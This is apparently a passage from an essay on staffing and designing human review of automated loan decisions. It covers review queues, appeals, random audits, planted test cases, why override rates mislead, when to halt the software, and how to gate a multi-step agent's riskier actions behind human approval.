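| Total | 2,000 | 12 on average | 400 |

The 1,600 early reviews include 80 test cases, leaving 1,520 real applications. About 1,200 of these should be proposed refusals and 320 proposed approvals, because missed payments will reveal bad approvals anyway.

The lender should have people review the cases in which the software is most likely to be wrong, since reviewing the rest can add more mistakes than it removes. Many of these cases will have scores close to the cut-off. But if a credit agency has mixed up two people with the same name, the software may give the wrong person a very low score with high confidence. The review queue should therefore also include applications with missing or contradictory data, and refusals that look surprising given the applicant's income and savings. Leaving the other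 8,480 loan decisions to software alone goes further than the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which a radiologist still read every image.

Appeals need more time because the applicant may send new evidence. The reviewer must be someone who has not handled the case before, because people don't like finding their own mistakes. If 200 of roughly 4,000 refused applicants appeal, the reviews take about 67 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost under $2,700 a month. The lender would therefore find it hard to argue that reviewing appeals was commercially unreasonable.

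The random audit samples 100 of the 2,800 refusals that nobody would otherwise read. Two people judge each case without seeing the score or each other's answer, and a senior loan officer settles any disagreements. The lender should hold these applicants' letters until the audit is finished, so that anyone who was about to be refused by mistake gets the loan.

The lender needs about three full-time reviewers to cover 400 hours of review a month, since each has roughly 133 hours left after leave, training and meetings. If one is ill for a month, the other two have eight minutes per review instead of 12. The lender should decide in advance that when this happens, it will send fewer low-priority cases to the early queue and keep the time per case at 12 minutes. The 12-minute figure is a guess, so the lender should time some careful reviews before it hires anyone.

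### What a reviewer sees, and in what order

The best-supported choice is to give reviewers information the software lacks, which Allegheny's screeners had and the overseers in the European Commission's experiment did not. The lender's reviewers should have the applicant's bank statements and payslips and be able to phone the applicant. A ten-minute review is long enough for one short call, and often one question is enough, such as whether an unpaid debt on the file belongs to the applicant.

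The reviewer reads the application and records a provisional decision before the screen shows the software's score, the main reasons for it and any data the software was missing. The reviewer can then change their mind before making the final decision, and the system stores both decisions. This record also helps under Colorado's rules because it shows what the reviewer thought before seeing the score.

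The evidence for this order is weaker. Allegheny's screeners follow it, but Jobindex's recruiters made fairly balanced selections even though they saw the AI's list first. So the order rests mostly on judgement, though the lender can test it with its own data.

### Power to overrule and protection from speed targets

A reviewer should be able to reverse the software's decision without asking a manager. Colorado's October draft required reviewers of appeals to have actual authority to change the decision, appropriate training, and protection from steering or retaliation. The lender should give its other reviewers the same authority and protection, because a wrong refusal does the same damage whether or not the applicant appeals.

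Agreeing with the software should also take as much work as disagreeing. If reviewers have to write an explanation only when they overrule it, a tired reviewer will find reasons to agree. Reviewers should write one sentence for every decision, naming the document or fact that settled it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) warns that human decision-making is not always better or more transparent than an algorithm's. Written reasons let someone check the reviewers' decisions too, including for bias against particular groups.

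Speed targets like Cigna's monthly scorecards could undo most of this. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, says his industry measured how fast recruiters made decisions but never how they made them. Under Colorado's rules, a lender that boasts about its reviewers' speed creates evidence against itself.

The lender still needs to know how long reviews take so that it can hire enough people. It should use team averages for this and look at an individual's times only when they are implausibly short. A reviewer could easily get around a compulsory minimum time by leaving a file open, so a log of which documents the reviewer opened is more informative. Reviewers should report to the risk department rather than the sales manager, whose bonus may depend on the number of loans. This last rule is based more on common sense than on any study of lenders.

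### Planted test cases

To measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes, the lender needs cases whose right answer it already knows. It can make them from old applications in which someone later found a mistake, for instance when an appeal showed that the software had read a weekly wage as a monthly one. Staff change the names and details, put the mistake back, and add the case to the ordinary queue. The reviewers know that the queue includes test cases but not which ones they are, and the system stops the result before anyone sends a letter.

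Each month the lender plants 40 cases in which the software is wrong and 40 in which it is right. The correct cases are needed because a reviewer who reversed every decision would catch every mistake. The errors should also vary, because a team may reliably spot a misread payslip but miss that the software has penalised somebody for maternity leave.

Because the system stores both a provisional and a final decision, the lender can also use the test cases to check whether seeing the score helps reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 26 of the 40 mistakes before they see the score but only 18 afterwards, and wrongly reverse six of the 40 good decisions before they see it but only one afterwards. Hiding the score would then let them catch eight more mistakes, but they would also wrongly reverse five more good decisions.

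If 15% of the 1,520 real cases in the queue are wrong, the provisional decisions would correct about 148 mistakes and add 194, while the final decisions would correct about 103 and add 32. In this example, the lender should keep showing the score, even though it makes reviewers miss more of the software's mistakes. With different results, the lender should stop showing it. The lender should combine several months of results before deciding, because a catch rate of 60% in one month's 40 cases has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

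The idea of using planted cases comes mostly from expert judgement, and I know of no trial showing that they improve loan decisions. Reviewers may also learn to recognise them. But without them, or something like them, the lender would be guessing at its catch rate.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the simplest number to report, but it is nearly useless on its own. The table shows two lenders whose reviewers each examine 1,000 cases.

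| | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 20 | 150 |
| Mistakes corrected | 16 | 15 |
| Good decisions reversed | 4 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong after review | 8 | 140 |

A manager could not tell these lenders apart by their override rates. The planted cases would show the difference in a month, because the first lender's team should catch about 32 of the 40 mistakes and the second lender's team about four.

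A high rate of disagreement with the software is also poor evidence of quality unless someone has checked which decisions were right, since reviewers may be correcting bad decisions or reversing good ones at random. Colorado's rules treat a decision against the software as evidence of independence. This creates a small risk that a lender worried about showing independence might quietly encourage its staff to disagree now and then, and some applicants would lose loans they should have had.

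The lender should therefore report the override rate together with the catch rate, the false reversal rate and the mistakes found in the audit. It should also compare these figures between groups of applicants, because the average can be acceptable even when the software treats one group badly. The share of appeals that succeed is useful only for spotting sudden changes.

### When to stop the software

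Before it switches the software on, the lender should decide what result would lead it to stop automatic refusals, because managers will find reasons to wait for more data once the software is making money.

Suppose the lender expects 2% of the unread refusals to be wrong, so a monthly audit of 100 should find about two mistakes. The lender could set the limit for stopping the software at six. If the true rate is still 2%, an audit will reach that limit by chance only about once in five years. If the rate has risen to 8%, each audit has about an 82% chance of reaching it. A limit of four would catch problems sooner, but it would stop the software about once every seven months even if the rate were still 2%, and people would soon ignore it.

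Stopping the automated refusals is difficult because reading all 2,800 at ten minutes each would take 467 hours, more than the whole team has. The lender needs a fallback, such as the previous version of the software if it did not have the same fault, or a message telling applicants that their decision will take longer. It also needs to name a person in the risk department who can stop the refusals without permission from sales.

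The lender should respond differently if the reviewers' catch rate drops, since the software may be no worse than before. It should first check the reviewers' workload and training. But if it relies on these reviewers to make the riskiest decisions safe, it should hold those decisions until the catch rate recovers.

Auditors can tell whether the facts were right and whether the refusal followed the lender's criteria, but even a perfect audit can't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could find out by approving a few randomly chosen applicants just below the cut-off. It would lose money on those who defaulted, but without this test it may keep refusing good customers for years without knowing.

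### Agents that take many small actions

The design so far is for software that makes one proposal per application. An agent, meaning software that carries out a multi-step task by itself, might instead collect the bank statements, write to the applicant, order a credit report, correct the file and draft the decision. Suppose it takes 30 actions per application, or 300,000 a month. If a person approved each action in ten seconds, the work would take 833 hours a month, more than twice the review team's total hours.

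A reviewer who approves each step separately can also miss a mistake that is obvious in the whole file. Suppose the agent reads a monthly income of $5,200 as $2,500. It then calculates the applicant's debts as a share of income, compares the result with the lender's limit and drafts a refusal. Each later step follows correctly from the wrong income, so it looks reasonable on its own. A reviewer who compares the draft with the original bank statement has a good chance of noticing the error.

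It makes more sense to divide the actions by how much harm they can do and how easily someone can undo them. The agent can read documents and do calculations without permission, but the system should block it from sending a refusal or changing an applicant's recorded income until a person approves. Even one approval per application would mean 10,000 approvals a month. At a minute each, they would take 167 hours, which would require more than one extra reviewer. To avoid adding staff, the lender could let the agent send routine refusals and rely on the audit, as it does with the simpler software, or give the agent less to do.

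Agents also complicate compliance with Colorado's law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that an output can count as an influence if it filters or narrows the information a person considers. An agent that decides which five pages of a file the reviewer should read may therefore influence the decision even if it gives no score. The law firm also warns that employees may use AI tools on their own initiative. A loan officer who asks a general-purpose assistant to rank two applicants could create duties that the lender doesn't know it has.

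Supervising agents is work that employers have been slow to plan for. Staney cites a survey of nearly 5,000 workers in which 59% of those using several AI systems said delegating to and managing them had become a meaningful part of their job. Only 24% said it appeared in their job description or performance goals. If the lender's three reviewers also have to supervise an agent and nobody budgets time for it, they will have to take that time from the 12 minutes they have for each applicant.
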